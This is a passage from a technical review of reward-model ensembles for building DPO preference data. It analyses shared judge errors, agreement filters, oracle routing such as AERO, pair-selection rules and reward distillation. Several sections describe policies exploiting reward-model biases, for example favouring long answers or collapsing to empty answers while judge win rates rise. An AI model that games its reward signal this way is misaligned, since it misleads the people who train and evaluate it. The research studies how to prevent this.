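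| Case 1: true quality | 1 | −1 |
| Case 1: error shared by all judges | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: true quality | −1 | 1 |
| Case 2: error shared by all judges | 2 | −2 |

The scores are identical in both cases, although the judges are right in the first and have the order backwards in the second. The general proof uses any function $h(x,a)$ that averages zero over the possible responses. Adding $h$ to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged, so disagreement and every other statistic that depends only on the scores also stay the same. Adding judges that share the same error does not help detect it.

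Pessimistic scores have the same limitation. In the simple model with no offsets, the minimum over the judges is $q + c + \min_j u_j$, which includes all of the shared error $c$. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation also leaves $c$ in place, so both rules discount a response only for the judges' individual errors.

### How far selection overrates the winner

Afrin and Shihab also put an upper bound on the overestimate of the highest-scored of $K$ candidates. They assume that the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution. Let $R$ be the mean score, $\bar b$ the mean offset and $v$ the variance in this sub-Gaussian bound, which for normally distributed errors can equal $\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$. The selected response $\hat a$ then satisfies

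$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,\hat a) - q(x,\hat a)\big] \le \bar b(x) + \sqrt{2v\log K}$$

The proof uses the fact that the selected response's error is at most the largest error among the $K$ candidates. The square root bounds the average size of that largest error, whether or not the candidates' errors are independent.

With $K = 16$, no offset and the same correlation of 0.65, the bound falls as the ensemble grows, but not by much:

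| Judges | Error variance of the mean | Effective number | Bound | Bound with uncorrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.21 | 2.14 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 1.92 | 0.53 |
| No limit | 0.65 | 1.54 | 1.90 | 0 |

Five judges lower the bound by 15%, but sampling 47 candidates instead of 16 raises it back to 2.35.

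The bound is also loose. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normally distributed errors and qualities, the actual overestimate never exceeded 56% of the bound. If true quality has a variance of one, the average overestimate in the example is 1.25 for one judge and 0.97 for five. The selected response's true quality rises only from 1.25 to 1.35, whereas five judges with uncorrelated errors would raise it to 1.61.

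The average overestimate of a West-of-N pair's margin is at most $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$, which is 4.00 for five judges and 4.71 for one. Afrin and Shihab prove the same limit on how much worse the selected response is than the best of the $K$ candidates.

The result extends to candidates that depend on earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero and remain sub-Gaussian given everything that came before. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated training, as in iterative DPO, can break this condition. If all the judges overrate confident answers, the first round makes the policy more confident, and the second round then starts from responses that the judges overrate on average. Their bound also applies only to the responses selected for the data, not to what a policy writes after DPO has trained on them.

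### What an agreement filter keeps and discards

An invented dataset makes the cost to a filter concrete. Suppose five judges label 1,000 pairs by majority vote. On 900 pairs, each judge independently picks the worse response 20% of the time. On the other 100, all five pick the worse response because they share a preference for long answers. A filter then keeps only the pairs on which the judges are unanimous:

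| | Pairs | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000 | 152 | 15% |
| Kept by the filter | 395 | 100 | 25% |
| Discarded by the filter | 605 | 52 | 9% |

The filter removes almost every wrong label that came from individual errors, but it also discards 553 correctly labelled pairs and keeps all 100 shared errors. As a result, the share of wrong labels in the training data rises. Without shared errors, the same filter would have cut that share from 5.8% to 0.1%. At these error rates, the filter makes the data less accurate once shared errors affect more than about 3% of the pairs.

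Kohli's results are more favourable to filtering. The nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 90.9% of these unanimous labels were correct, compared with 72.0% of majority labels overall. Unanimity was therefore informative, though far less so than for independent judges, whose unanimous labels would have been correct about 99.99% of the time. Keeping only the unanimous items would also discard the other 681, about 430 of which the majority had labelled correctly.

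All nine models were wrong on 51 items. They gave the same wrong label on about 29 of these and split between the two possible wrong labels on the rest. A preference pair has only one possible wrong label, so a unanimity filter would keep every pair that all the judges got wrong. Some of the 51 may be ambiguous items rather than model errors, because Kohli chose a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most.

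The mistakes were also systematic. On the items that all nine models got wrong, 51% of the confusions were wrong choices of "contradiction", although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items. Systematic mistakes like these are probably more harmful in DPO data than the same number of random ones, because the policy can learn them as a general preference. In the invented dataset, the 100 remaining wrong labels all favour length, and few other errors remain to dilute that pattern.

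### The theorem that averaging converges

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a result that seems to contradict this. They draw $n$ reward models independently from one distribution, such as repeated training runs, and average their scores into $R_n$. They then consider the policy that exactly maximises $R_n$ minus a KL penalty. As $n$ grows, its true reward converges to that of the best policy for the true reward $r^*$, with an expected gap that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

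The proof first bounds the gap in true reward by a constant times the root-mean-square difference between $R_n$ and $r^*$ on the base model's responses. It then shows that this difference shrinks as $n$ grows, because averaging $n$ independent, zero-mean errors divides their variance by $n$.

The second step depends on the assumption

$$\mathbb{E}[r_i(x,y)] = r^*(x,y) \quad \text{for every prompt and response}$$

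In other words, the reward models must be right on average about every response. This assumption decides between the two results, because it rules out a shared error. If the expected score is instead $r^* + c$, the mean squared difference becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_n - r^*)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[c^2] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{n}$$

As the ensemble grows, the second term still vanishes but the first remains, so the average converges to $r^* + c$ and the policy ends up optimal for the wrong reward.

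Reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds can be independent draws from the possible training runs and still share every bias that comes from the data or the base model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave systematic bias to future work. Eisenstein and colleagues found that separately pretrained reward models all rewarded the same shortcut in factual summaries, which is evidence that even a diverse ensemble can share a bias.

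Even when the assumption holds, a developer cannot use the theorem to work out how many reward models to train, because its constant contains a factor that can be as large as $e^{2B/\lambda}$, where rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$ and $\lambda$ is the weight of the KL penalty. For $B = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, that is about 485 million.

A weak penalty also magnifies a shared error. Under the optimal policy, a shared overestimate of one point raises a response's probability relative to correctly scored responses by a factor of $e^{1/\lambda}$, which is about 7.4 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\lambda = 0.1$. The same would hold for DPO's $\beta$ in the ideal case of unlimited sampled labels.

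Monteiro Paes and colleagues also describe a gap in preference data that could produce shared errors. Suppose labellers never compare an answer that uses web search with an answer from memory. Adding ten points to every search answer's score then changes none of the margins in the data, so the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same. Training therefore does not determine which kind of answer should score higher.

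A synthetic pipeline might still pair a search answer with one from memory, and the label would then depend on a difference that the reward model never learned. If the members of an ensemble happened to assign different values to that difference, they would disagree and a filter could remove the pair. But if their common base model led them all to assign the same value, they would agree without any evidence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues present the example only as a mathematical argument, so it is an open question which of these happens in practice.

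### Measuring a shared error from outside

Estimating the shared error requires a reference outside the ensemble, such as human labels, an answer checker or another reward model. Errors in the reference make the judges' measured errors correlated, because every judge appears to underrate a response that the reference overrates. Afrin and Shihab show that an independent reference error of variance $\tau^2$ adds $\tau^2$ to the measured error variance of the ensemble mean and leaves disagreement between the judges unchanged.

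The distortion can be severe. If five judges have uncorrelated errors of variance one, and the reference has an independent error of the same variance, the judges' measured errors will have a correlation of 0.5. The ensemble will then seem to be worth 1.67 judges instead of five. Low effective numbers therefore need careful interpretation when the reference is a single reward model.

Afrin and Shihab propose using two references. They compute each response's error against each reference and take the covariance between the two sets of errors. The references' errors drop out if they are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. In a simulation where the true error variance of the mean was 0.625, a single noisy reference gave estimates from 0.87 to 1.63, while two references gave about 0.62 every time.

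Real reward models may not satisfy the condition. Two held-out reward models, one based on Llama and one on Mistral, ranked answers to school mathematics problems with a correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so their rankings tended to conflict. This is a problem for DPO pipelines, which often use reward models because open-ended answers cannot be checked automatically.

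A reliable reference would still have to cover many examples. Afrin and Shihab used 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems to try to turn the estimated error variance into a guaranteed limit on overestimation. In all 855 combinations they tested, the limit was no tighter than the range of possible scores already implied. They estimate that a useful guarantee would require around 100,000 pairs.

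### Six selection rules on mathematics problems

Mathematics problems at least let researchers check the selected answer exactly. For their main test with real models, Afrin and Shihab used 320 GSM8K problems and sampled up to 32 answers to each from SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model. Five reward models scored the answers: three DeBERTa models from one series, one based on Gemma and one on Mistral. The researchers used 200 problems to fit and check the methods and the other 120 for the final test.

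They compared six ways of using the scores. Two of them need explaining. Covariance weighting gives the judges unequal weights chosen to minimise the error variance of the average. CARE is an existing method that models hidden influences common to several judges, which is one way of adding the assumptions that the scores alone lack. With five judges and 32 answers, the results were:

| Selection rule | Correct answers selected, out of 120 | Share |
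|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 | 7.5% |
| CARE | 11 | 9.2% |
| Plain mean | 12 | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 13 | 10.8% |
| Mean minus a disagreement penalty | 13 | 10.8% |
| Covariance weighting | 13 | 10.8% |

The conservative rules solved one more problem than the plain mean, but no rule differed reliably from it. A correct answer was available for only 44 of the 120 problems, so every rule failed on most of the 120.

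Using an ensemble helped a little. Five judges together selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points), and they overrated the selected answer less. Only covariance weighting did no worse than the plain mean on overrating, so the minimum and the disagreement penalty had no advantage there either.

The test is too narrow to show whether pessimism is useful in general. SmolLM2 solved only 3% of the problems, which left few correct answers to select. For the conservative rules, the interval for the difference from the mean ran from −1.7 to 4.2 points, so a moderate benefit remains possible. The pattern agrees with earlier best-of-n experiments, in which averaging several reward models provided most of the gain and pessimism added little.

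### A DPO pilot that selects for disagreement

Afrin and Shihab also ran a small DPO experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Over three rounds, they trained one group of policies on the most disputed prompts and another on an equal number of random prompts, using mean-score labels for both. A held-out judge then scored the final policies' responses to 120 prompts.

The researchers repeated the comparison with three random seeds. The group trained on disputed prompts scored higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, an average of 0.023. The 95% interval runs from −0.023 to 0.069, so the experiment does not show whether training on disputed prompts helps.

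With only three seeds, the exact test that Afrin and Shihab used could not have produced a significant result. The test calculates how often randomly flipping the signs of the per-seed differences would give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. Three differences have eight sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25, which is what they obtained. Getting below 0.05 requires at least six seeds. The 120 evaluation prompts cannot make up for the small number of seeds, because responses from the same trained policy are not independent training runs.

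The pilot selected for disagreement, so it does not test a filter that discards disputed pairs. It also selected whole prompts, based on the average disagreement over their responses' scores. Reward models can disagree about the scores of two responses but agree on the difference between them, so some pairs in the disputed group may have had reliable labels. Even if training on that group gave clearly better results, this would not be evidence against filtering, because difficult prompts can be useful for training while the wrongly labelled pairs among them still do harm.

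Afrin and Shihab list the comparisons that a full study would need. They carried out only the first:

| Comparison with the disputed prompts | What must be equal | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | Pairs, generated tokens and judge calls | Does selecting for disagreement have any effect? |
| Prompts matched for length | Prompt and response lengths | Do disputed prompts simply bring longer responses? |
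| Prompts matched for initial reward | Ensemble scores before training | Would any equally difficult prompts do as well? |
| Prompts matched for update size | Size of the gradients or of the change in weights | Does the group merely take larger training steps? |
| Minimum instead of mean scores for the labels | Selected data and training budget | Does the result depend on the averaging rule? |

The last comparison comes closest to testing pessimistic labels under DPO, but the researchers did not run it. With hard labels, taking the minimum would matter only for pairs whose order it reverses or that it moves across the near-tie threshold. If those pairs made up 5% of the data, the two groups would train on almost identical data, and a small difference between them would be weak evidence about the effect of pessimism.

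A test of filtering would also need a group missing from the list, trained on the pairs whose margins the reward models disagree about least. The final measure would need to be independent of the ensemble, such as accuracy on questions with checkable answers.

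## Sending doubtful pairs to a stronger labeller

A developer with access to a better labeller, such as a person or a much larger model, can let the ensemble label the easy pairs and send the doubtful ones to that labeller instead of discarding them.

### Pairs to trust and pairs to ask about

Suppose an ensemble gives one response an average probability $\bar p > 50\%$ of being better, and that these probabilities are accurate. The ensemble's label is then wrong with probability $1-\bar p$. Sending the pair to an outside labeller with an error rate of $e$ therefore prevents $1-\bar p-e$ wrong labels on average. At $e = 10\%$, sending out a pair with $\bar p = 55\%$ prevents 0.35 wrong labels, but sending out one with $\bar p = 95\%$ adds 0.05. The outside labeller should therefore get the pairs with $\bar p$ closest to 50%, and the ensemble should label those with high $\bar p$.

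Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, show how much the choice of labeller matters. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO, sampled eight new responses per prompt, chose pairs by the difference in implicit reward and labelled them with the reward model PairRM. Pairs with the smallest differences gave better policies than random pairs, and pairs with the largest differences gave worse ones. The implicit rewards agreed with PairRM on only 55% of the smallest-difference pairs, compared with 63% of the largest. If the policy had labelled the smallest-difference pairs itself, 45% of the labels would have been wrong by PairRM's standard.

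### How AERO divides the prompts

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, use an ensemble for both purposes during online DPO. In each round, the current policy writes 20 responses to each of 128 prompts. A reward ensemble with 20 small heads on one shared encoder scores them, and each head votes for its favourite. If $v_j$ is the share of votes for response $j$, disagreement about the prompt is the vote entropy

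$$\mathrm{VE}(x) = -\sum_j v_j \log v_j$$

A unanimous vote has an entropy of 0, a 10–10 split has 0.69 and 20 different favourites have 3.0. AERO sets the threshold with Otsu's method, which comes from image processing. The method tries every split of the round's values into a low and a high group, and picks the one that maximises $w_0 w_1 (u_0 - u_1)^2$, where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the groups' shares of the prompts and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are their mean entropies. Prompts in the high group go to the oracle, a larger reward model called Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B that stands in for a human labeller. The ensemble labels the rest. Because the threshold is relative to the round's values, some prompts stay with the ensemble even when entropy is high for nearly all of them.

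The two branches choose their pairs differently:

- For the oracle, AERO picks one head at random and takes its favourite response. It pairs this with the response whose margin against it varies most between heads.
- For the ensemble, AERO considers all 190 possible pairs and takes the one whose average preference probability is furthest from 50%. The favoured response becomes the chosen one.

DPO trains the policy on both kinds of pair, with $\beta = 0.1$. The ensemble learns only from the oracle's labels, which keeps its own mistakes out of its training data. In the first eight rounds, every prompt goes to the oracle because the new heads' predictions are not yet informative.

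Before choosing a pair, both branches remove ambiguous ones. The filter computes the entropy of each head's preference probability, averages it over the heads and rejects the pair if the result exceeds 0.6. A head with a probability between 29% and 71% has an entropy above that limit. Applied to the earlier example of four reward models, the filter gives:

| Probability that the first response is better | Average | Mean entropy | Filter |
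|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | 0.20 | Keeps |
| 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 50% | 0.20 | Keeps |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0.69 | Removes |

The filter therefore removes aleatoric uncertainty and ignores disagreement between the heads. This suits the oracle branch, because an outside label can resolve a disagreement but can't help much when the two responses are about equally good. The filter seldom changes the outcome in the ensemble branch, where AERO has already looked for the most confident of 190 pairs. The mean entropy of the heads is never higher than the entropy of their average probability, so a pair with an average probability above 71% always passes. In the main experiment, the filter left about 2% of the ensemble's prompts without a usable pair, compared with about 9% of the oracle's.

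### Results, and the quality of the ensemble's labels

Singhal and colleagues trained three policies on UltraFeedback prompts. They compared AERO with ordinary online DPO, where the oracle labels a pair for every prompt, and with SEA, an earlier method that also lets an ensemble write some labels but does not use disagreement to decide which. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the number of oracle labels in brackets:

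| Policy | Before training | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.1% | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1% | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.7% | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO matched or slightly beat SEA with 30–40% fewer oracle labels. The benefit for the largest policy is less certain. It comes from a single run and did not appear on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, where the style-controlled win rate was 17.0% before training and 17.2% after.

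In a separate run of 100 rounds, Singhal and colleagues checked the ensemble's labels against the oracle without using the oracle's answers for training. The oracle agreed with 76.4% of 6,381 labels. This is low, given that these were the pairs the ensemble was most confident about, on the prompts where its members disagreed least. Choosing the pair with the highest confidence out of 190 probably also favours pairs on which the ensemble is overconfident, just as West-of-N favours overrated responses. The ensemble supplied 55% of the labels in the full runs with the smallest policy, so at this error rate about 13% of all training pairs would contradict the oracle.

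Further tests on that policy measured the win rate against the untrained model, as judged by the same oracle that supplied the labels. Choosing which prompts to send to the oracle by disagreement gave a higher average win rate than choosing the same share at random, at every label budget. The entropy filter made little difference until the second half of training, when the version with the filter had a slightly higher win rate. Also sending the ensemble's less confident pairs to the oracle raised the number of labels to about 38,000 and slightly lowered the win rate.

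The number of oracle labels had little effect on the final win rate. Sending a fixed 15% of prompts to the oracle used 10,400 oracle labels and gave a win rate of 66.2%, while sending 65% used 39,800 and gave 66.8%. AERO's own threshold sent about 46% of prompts to the oracle and reached 63.8–64.6%. Each fixed share was run only once, so the ranking may be due to chance. But if the ensemble's labels were much less useful for DPO than the oracle's, nearly four times as many oracle labels should have produced a clear gain.

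One explanation is that vote entropy measures doubt about which response is best, while a training pair also needs a worse one. If two responses are equally good, the heads may split 10–10 between them. That puts the prompt well above the median entropy of 0.41, so it probably goes to the oracle, even if every head agrees that both responses beat a third. Another explanation is that the ensemble's pairs suit DPO better because their responses differ more. Singhal and colleagues did not train a policy on the ensemble's pairs with the oracle's labels, which would have separated the effect of the label from the effect of the pair. They also did not train one on the ensemble's labels alone, with the disputed prompts discarded, so we can't tell from AERO how well an ensemble filter would work without an oracle.

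### Nine ways to choose what a judge compares

*ActiveUltraFeedback* addresses label quality by having an outside judge label every pair. Thirty open models, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answer each prompt. An ensemble of 20 heads on a frozen reward model estimates upper and lower bounds for each answer's reward, and a selection rule uses these bounds to pick two answers. Qwen3-235B then scores both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average becomes the chosen response. After every 64 prompts, the ensemble trains on the new labels.

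The researchers compared nine selection rules on about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Four of them do not use the ensemble. The researchers used each dataset to train an eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The DPO column gives the average gain in percentage points on four benchmarks, and the last column the gain on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models:

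| Rule | Pair it selects | Chosen score | Rejected score | DPO gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four, and one of the other three | 4.75 | 3.81 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all 30, scored by the judge | 4.93 | 1.61 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | A large and a small Qwen model's answers, without a judge | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
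| InfoMax | Most uncertain preference | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | Two candidates for the best | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | Safest favourite and its strongest rival | 4.86 | 4.68 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | A candidate for the best and one for the worst | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest best-case margin | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

DRTS draws a random value between each answer's bounds and picks the answer with the highest value, then draws again and picks the answer with the lowest. It needs two judge scores per prompt, while MaxMin needs 30.

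DPO benefited from wide gaps. The four rules with an average gap of at least 1.6 points gained 11 to 14 percentage points, while the five with a gap below 1 gained less than five. InfoMax, the clearest case of selecting for uncertainty, did worse than random selection for DPO and about as well as random selection for reward models. It mostly picked answers from small, older models, whose quality is hard to predict. A reward model can learn from a comparison of two mediocre answers, but DPO makes one of them more probable relative to the other. The pairs an ensemble learns most from are therefore not necessarily the ones a policy should train on.

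The advantage of wide gaps is large enough to survive several doubts about its exact size:

- Over five seeds, the DPO gains averaged 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, somewhat less than in the table but still far above random selection. Their reward-model gains averaged only 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as for random pairs.
- AlpacaEval 2 contributed most to the averages. Without it, DRTS gained 8.3 points, random selection 3.6 and InfoMax 1.6.
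- With SimPO in place of DPO, random pairs gained 16.6 points and DRTS 18.1, so much of the advantage disappeared.
- When only the 15 largest models supplied answers, the gain from DRTS fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. A pipeline that samples only from the policy may have too few poor answers for the rule to find.

None of the nine rules selects the pair with the largest worst-case margin, which would be the pessimistic counterpart of DeltaUCB. MaxMinLCB uses worst-case estimates, but it pairs its top-ranked answer with the one most likely to beat it, so its poor result is not evidence against cautious selection.

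In early experiments, labels from a Skywork reward model led to significantly worse fine-tuned models than labels from the Qwen judge, even though the Skywork model scored higher on RewardBench 2 (83.9% compared with 74.4%).

### When random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether selecting pairs is worth the effort in online DPO, compared with a random baseline given the same labelling budget. It measured uncertainty using the policy itself rather than a reward-model ensemble. The method first picks the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated as the average negative log-probability of the sampled responses. From these it takes the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

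The policies had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions from UltraFeedback. The judges were an older DeBERTa reward model, a newer Skywork one, a safety model called Beaver and three sizes of GPT-5. The judge that labelled the pairs also measured the policy's win rate against its starting point, so Oh and colleagues added standard benchmarks as an independent check. The table shows some of the results, each averaged over three runs, with accuracy changes in percentage points:

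| Task and judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.18 | +0.29 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
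| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |

With GPT-5 judges, random selection had the higher win rate in all six comparisons. Non-random selection also made each cycle of labelling and training take about 20 times as long.

Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may still help fragile models by preventing collapse. By the end of one collapsed run, Gemma-2B was giving empty answers to all 16 sampled prompts, while its win rate under Beaver had risen above 70%. But the evidence for this benefit is weak. The large accuracy losses come with standard deviations of 14 to 19 points, roughly what one collapsed run out of three would produce. Such losses appear in six of the 27 settings with random selection and in three with active selection, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the last row of the table, only the selected pairs led to a collapse.

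These results count against one way of selecting pairs, which is to choose first by high entropy and then by large implicit differences. A request for a poem can have high entropy because many different poems would be good, and longer responses also raise the estimate because their log-probabilities add up over more words. Yang and colleagues had found that selecting for large implicit differences was worse than selecting at random. AERO tests ensemble disagreement more closely by comparing it with random routing, and disagreement did better. The small DPO pilot that trained on disputed prompts was inconclusive.

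### Why shared errors stay with the ensemble

An outside label can expose an error that all the ensemble's heads share, because the labeller may not make the same mistake. If all 20 heads prefer a long answer and the labeller prefers the short one, the conflict is visible, and training on the pair corrects every head. But when all the heads make the same mistake, their vote entropy is low, so AERO uses the ensemble's label instead of requesting an outside one.

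In the invented dataset of 1,000 pairs with 100 shared errors, sending the 605 disputed pairs to a perfect labeller would correct all 52 wrong labels among them and keep every pair in the data. The 100 shared errors would remain, so 10% of the labels would be wrong, compared with 25% if the developer discarded the disputed pairs.

A developer could look for these shared errors by also sending the stronger labeller a random sample of the unanimous pairs. In this example, 40 such pairs would contain about ten shared errors, probably enough for the developer to notice that the chosen answers were all too long. The audit of AERO's labels worked similarly and found 1,505 conflicts with the oracle among the pairs that routing had left with the ensemble. Some of these may be mistakes by the oracle, or pairs on which the heads were split, so the number of shared errors among them is unknown.

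Routing can still correct a shared error indirectly. If some disputed prompts involve a choice between a long and a short answer, the oracle's labels for those prompts may train the heads to stop favouring length elsewhere. Selecting pairs with wide gaps is more direct. DRTS and DeltaUCB often send the judge pairs that the ensemble ranks with high confidence, and if the judge reverses the order, that reveals a mistake.

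Relabelling doubtful pairs requires a labeller whose errors differ from the ensemble's. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the judge and the frozen reward model that the ensemble is built on both belong to the Qwen3 family, and the judge also wrote one of the 30 answers to each prompt. If Qwen3 models share a bias towards a certain style, neither the ensemble nor the judge would detect it.

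## Keeping the uncertainty in the training loss instead of the data

Sending doubtful pairs to a better labeller keeps them in the data, but the new labels cost money. A developer can also keep every pair by changing the loss so that training uses the reward models' scores or the disagreement between them. Some of these losses also address a weakness of DPO that filtering can't remove, because it occurs even when every label is correct.

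### Why correct labels still permit a bad policy

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) works out which policies minimise the DPO loss when each response appears in only one pair. It first assumes that training can set each response's probability separately. The loss on a hard label keeps falling as the implicit margin grows, so it approaches its minimum only as the rejected responses' probabilities approach zero. The chosen responses need only nonzero probability. A policy can therefore approach the minimum while giving almost all its probability to text that appears in no pair. The coefficient $\beta$ affects how fast training approaches such a policy but does not rule it out.

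Filtering allows even more of these degenerate policies, because each pair it removes leaves one fewer rejected response that has to lose its probability.

A real language model can't set each response's probability separately, because its responses share words and weights. Fisch and colleagues therefore also analyse a very simple language model in which a response's probability depends only on how often it uses each word. An invented example has a vocabulary of four words, with "the cat sat" as the chosen response and "the dog sat" as the rejected one. DPO raises the model's score for "cat" and lowers its score for "dog" by the same amount:

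| Change in the two scores | "the cat sat" | "the dog sat" | "cat cat cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.3% | 15% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 0.02% | 47% |
| 4 | 0.03% | Almost 0 | 90% |

The DPO loss improves in every row, yet the chosen response ends up far less likely than at the start. Fisch and colleagues prove that in this model an upper limit on the chosen response's probability never rises during training. They also show that the decline is faster when the two responses are very similar. A model that accounts for word order would be less prone to produce "cat cat cat", but Fisch and colleagues cite several studies in which DPO made the chosen responses less likely in real language models.

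### Fitting the size of a preference

Their first remedy is reward distillation, which trains the policy to reproduce a reward model's margins. If $m_r$ is the reward model's margin between two responses and $\hat m$ is the policy's implicit margin, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(m_r - \hat m)^2\big]$$

If the reward model scores one response two points above the other, the distillation loss is zero at an implicit margin of 2 and rises on either side. DPO with a hard label would keep increasing the margin past 2. Ordinary DPO would also reach a margin of 2 with unlimited sampled labels, but distillation takes the target directly from the scores and so avoids sampling noise.

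Distillation limits the damage when the reward model ranks a near-tie in the wrong order. If the reward model scores the worse response 0.1 points higher, distillation trains the policy towards a wrong preference of 0.1, while a hard label sets no limit on the size of the wrong preference. Distillation still passes large scoring errors to the policy in full.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) also stops at a finite margin, but it uses the same target margin for every pair. Suppose that target is 1, and A is preferred to B and B to C in the training data. IPO then puts A two points ahead of C. Adding a correctly labelled comparison of A with C sets a target of only 1 for that pair, and the best compromise reduces A's lead over C to 1.33. The extra evidence that A is better has therefore weakened the policy's preference for A. Distillation avoids this conflict because its margins all come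 from one set of scores.

Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation recovers the best policy for the reward model if the pairs cover every possible response. Real datasets fall far short of this. Distillation removes the incentive for infinite margins, but its loss, like the DPO loss, depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair. So on a limited dataset, it does not by itself stop probability from moving to responses outside the pairs.

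### From one reward model to several

To allow for errors in the reward model, Fisch and colleagues replace it with a set $S$ of plausible ones. The policy should maximise its improvement over the reference policy under whichever member rates that improvement lowest:

$$\max_\pi \min_{r \in S}\; \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]\Big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

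Subtracting the reference policy's average reward cancels any constant offset between the reward models. The loss they derive from this objective is

$$\min_{r \in S} \mathbb{E}\big[(m_r - \hat m)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

The first term trains the policy to match only one reward model, the one it already fits best. In practice, the algorithm chooses this model again for each batch. The second term penalises the policy for making responses unlikely if the reference policy often gives them, whether or not they appear in a pair. The KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in the RLHF objective.

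The derivation swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum. This is valid if $S$ also contains every weighted average of its members, but it can fail for a few separate reward models. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B 50% each, one reward model prefers A by two points, and another prefers B by two. Any shift makes the policy worse under one of the models, so the pessimistic choice is to stay at 50%. But a policy that matches either model at $\beta = 1$ gives 88% to that model's preferred response. With a small $\gamma$, the loss therefore moves the policy towards one model's preference, even though the optimum of the pessimistic objective is 50%.

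This makes the method less cautious than its objective suggests. It can still help if one reward model is right where the others are wrong and the policy happens to match that model.

### A test with a length bias

Fisch and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries. They trained a gold reward model on human comparisons and used it to relabel all the pairs. The clearly longer summary won in 61% of the relabelled pairs. They built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time. For the ensemble, they trained five reward models on subsets of each training set, chosen so that the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the pairs.

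When the longer summary won at most half of the pairs, all the distillation methods reached a significantly higher gold reward than DPO and IPO ($p < 0.01$), and the ensemble was generally best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the pairs, distillation from a single reward model did best and again significantly outperformed DPO. Adding only the KL penalty to ordinary DPO gave no advantage over the distillation methods, so fitting the scores seems to matter more than the penalty.

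The gold model wrote every label in this experiment, so none was wrong. The bias came from the choice of pairs, which left no wrong labels for a filter to remove. This is an advantage of the ensemble loss, but the researchers built the ensemble knowing what the bias was. When short summaries dominated the data, the policy mostly matched the reward models trained on the opposite bias. An ensemble of checkpoints from one training run brought no gain.

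A developer who knows about a length bias could also correct the data directly. If the longer summary wins 20% of 30,000 pairs, keeping equal numbers of longer-wins and shorter-wins pairs would leave 12,000 for ordinary DPO to train on. Fisch and colleagues did not include that run, so their results do not show whether the ensemble loss is better than rebalancing.

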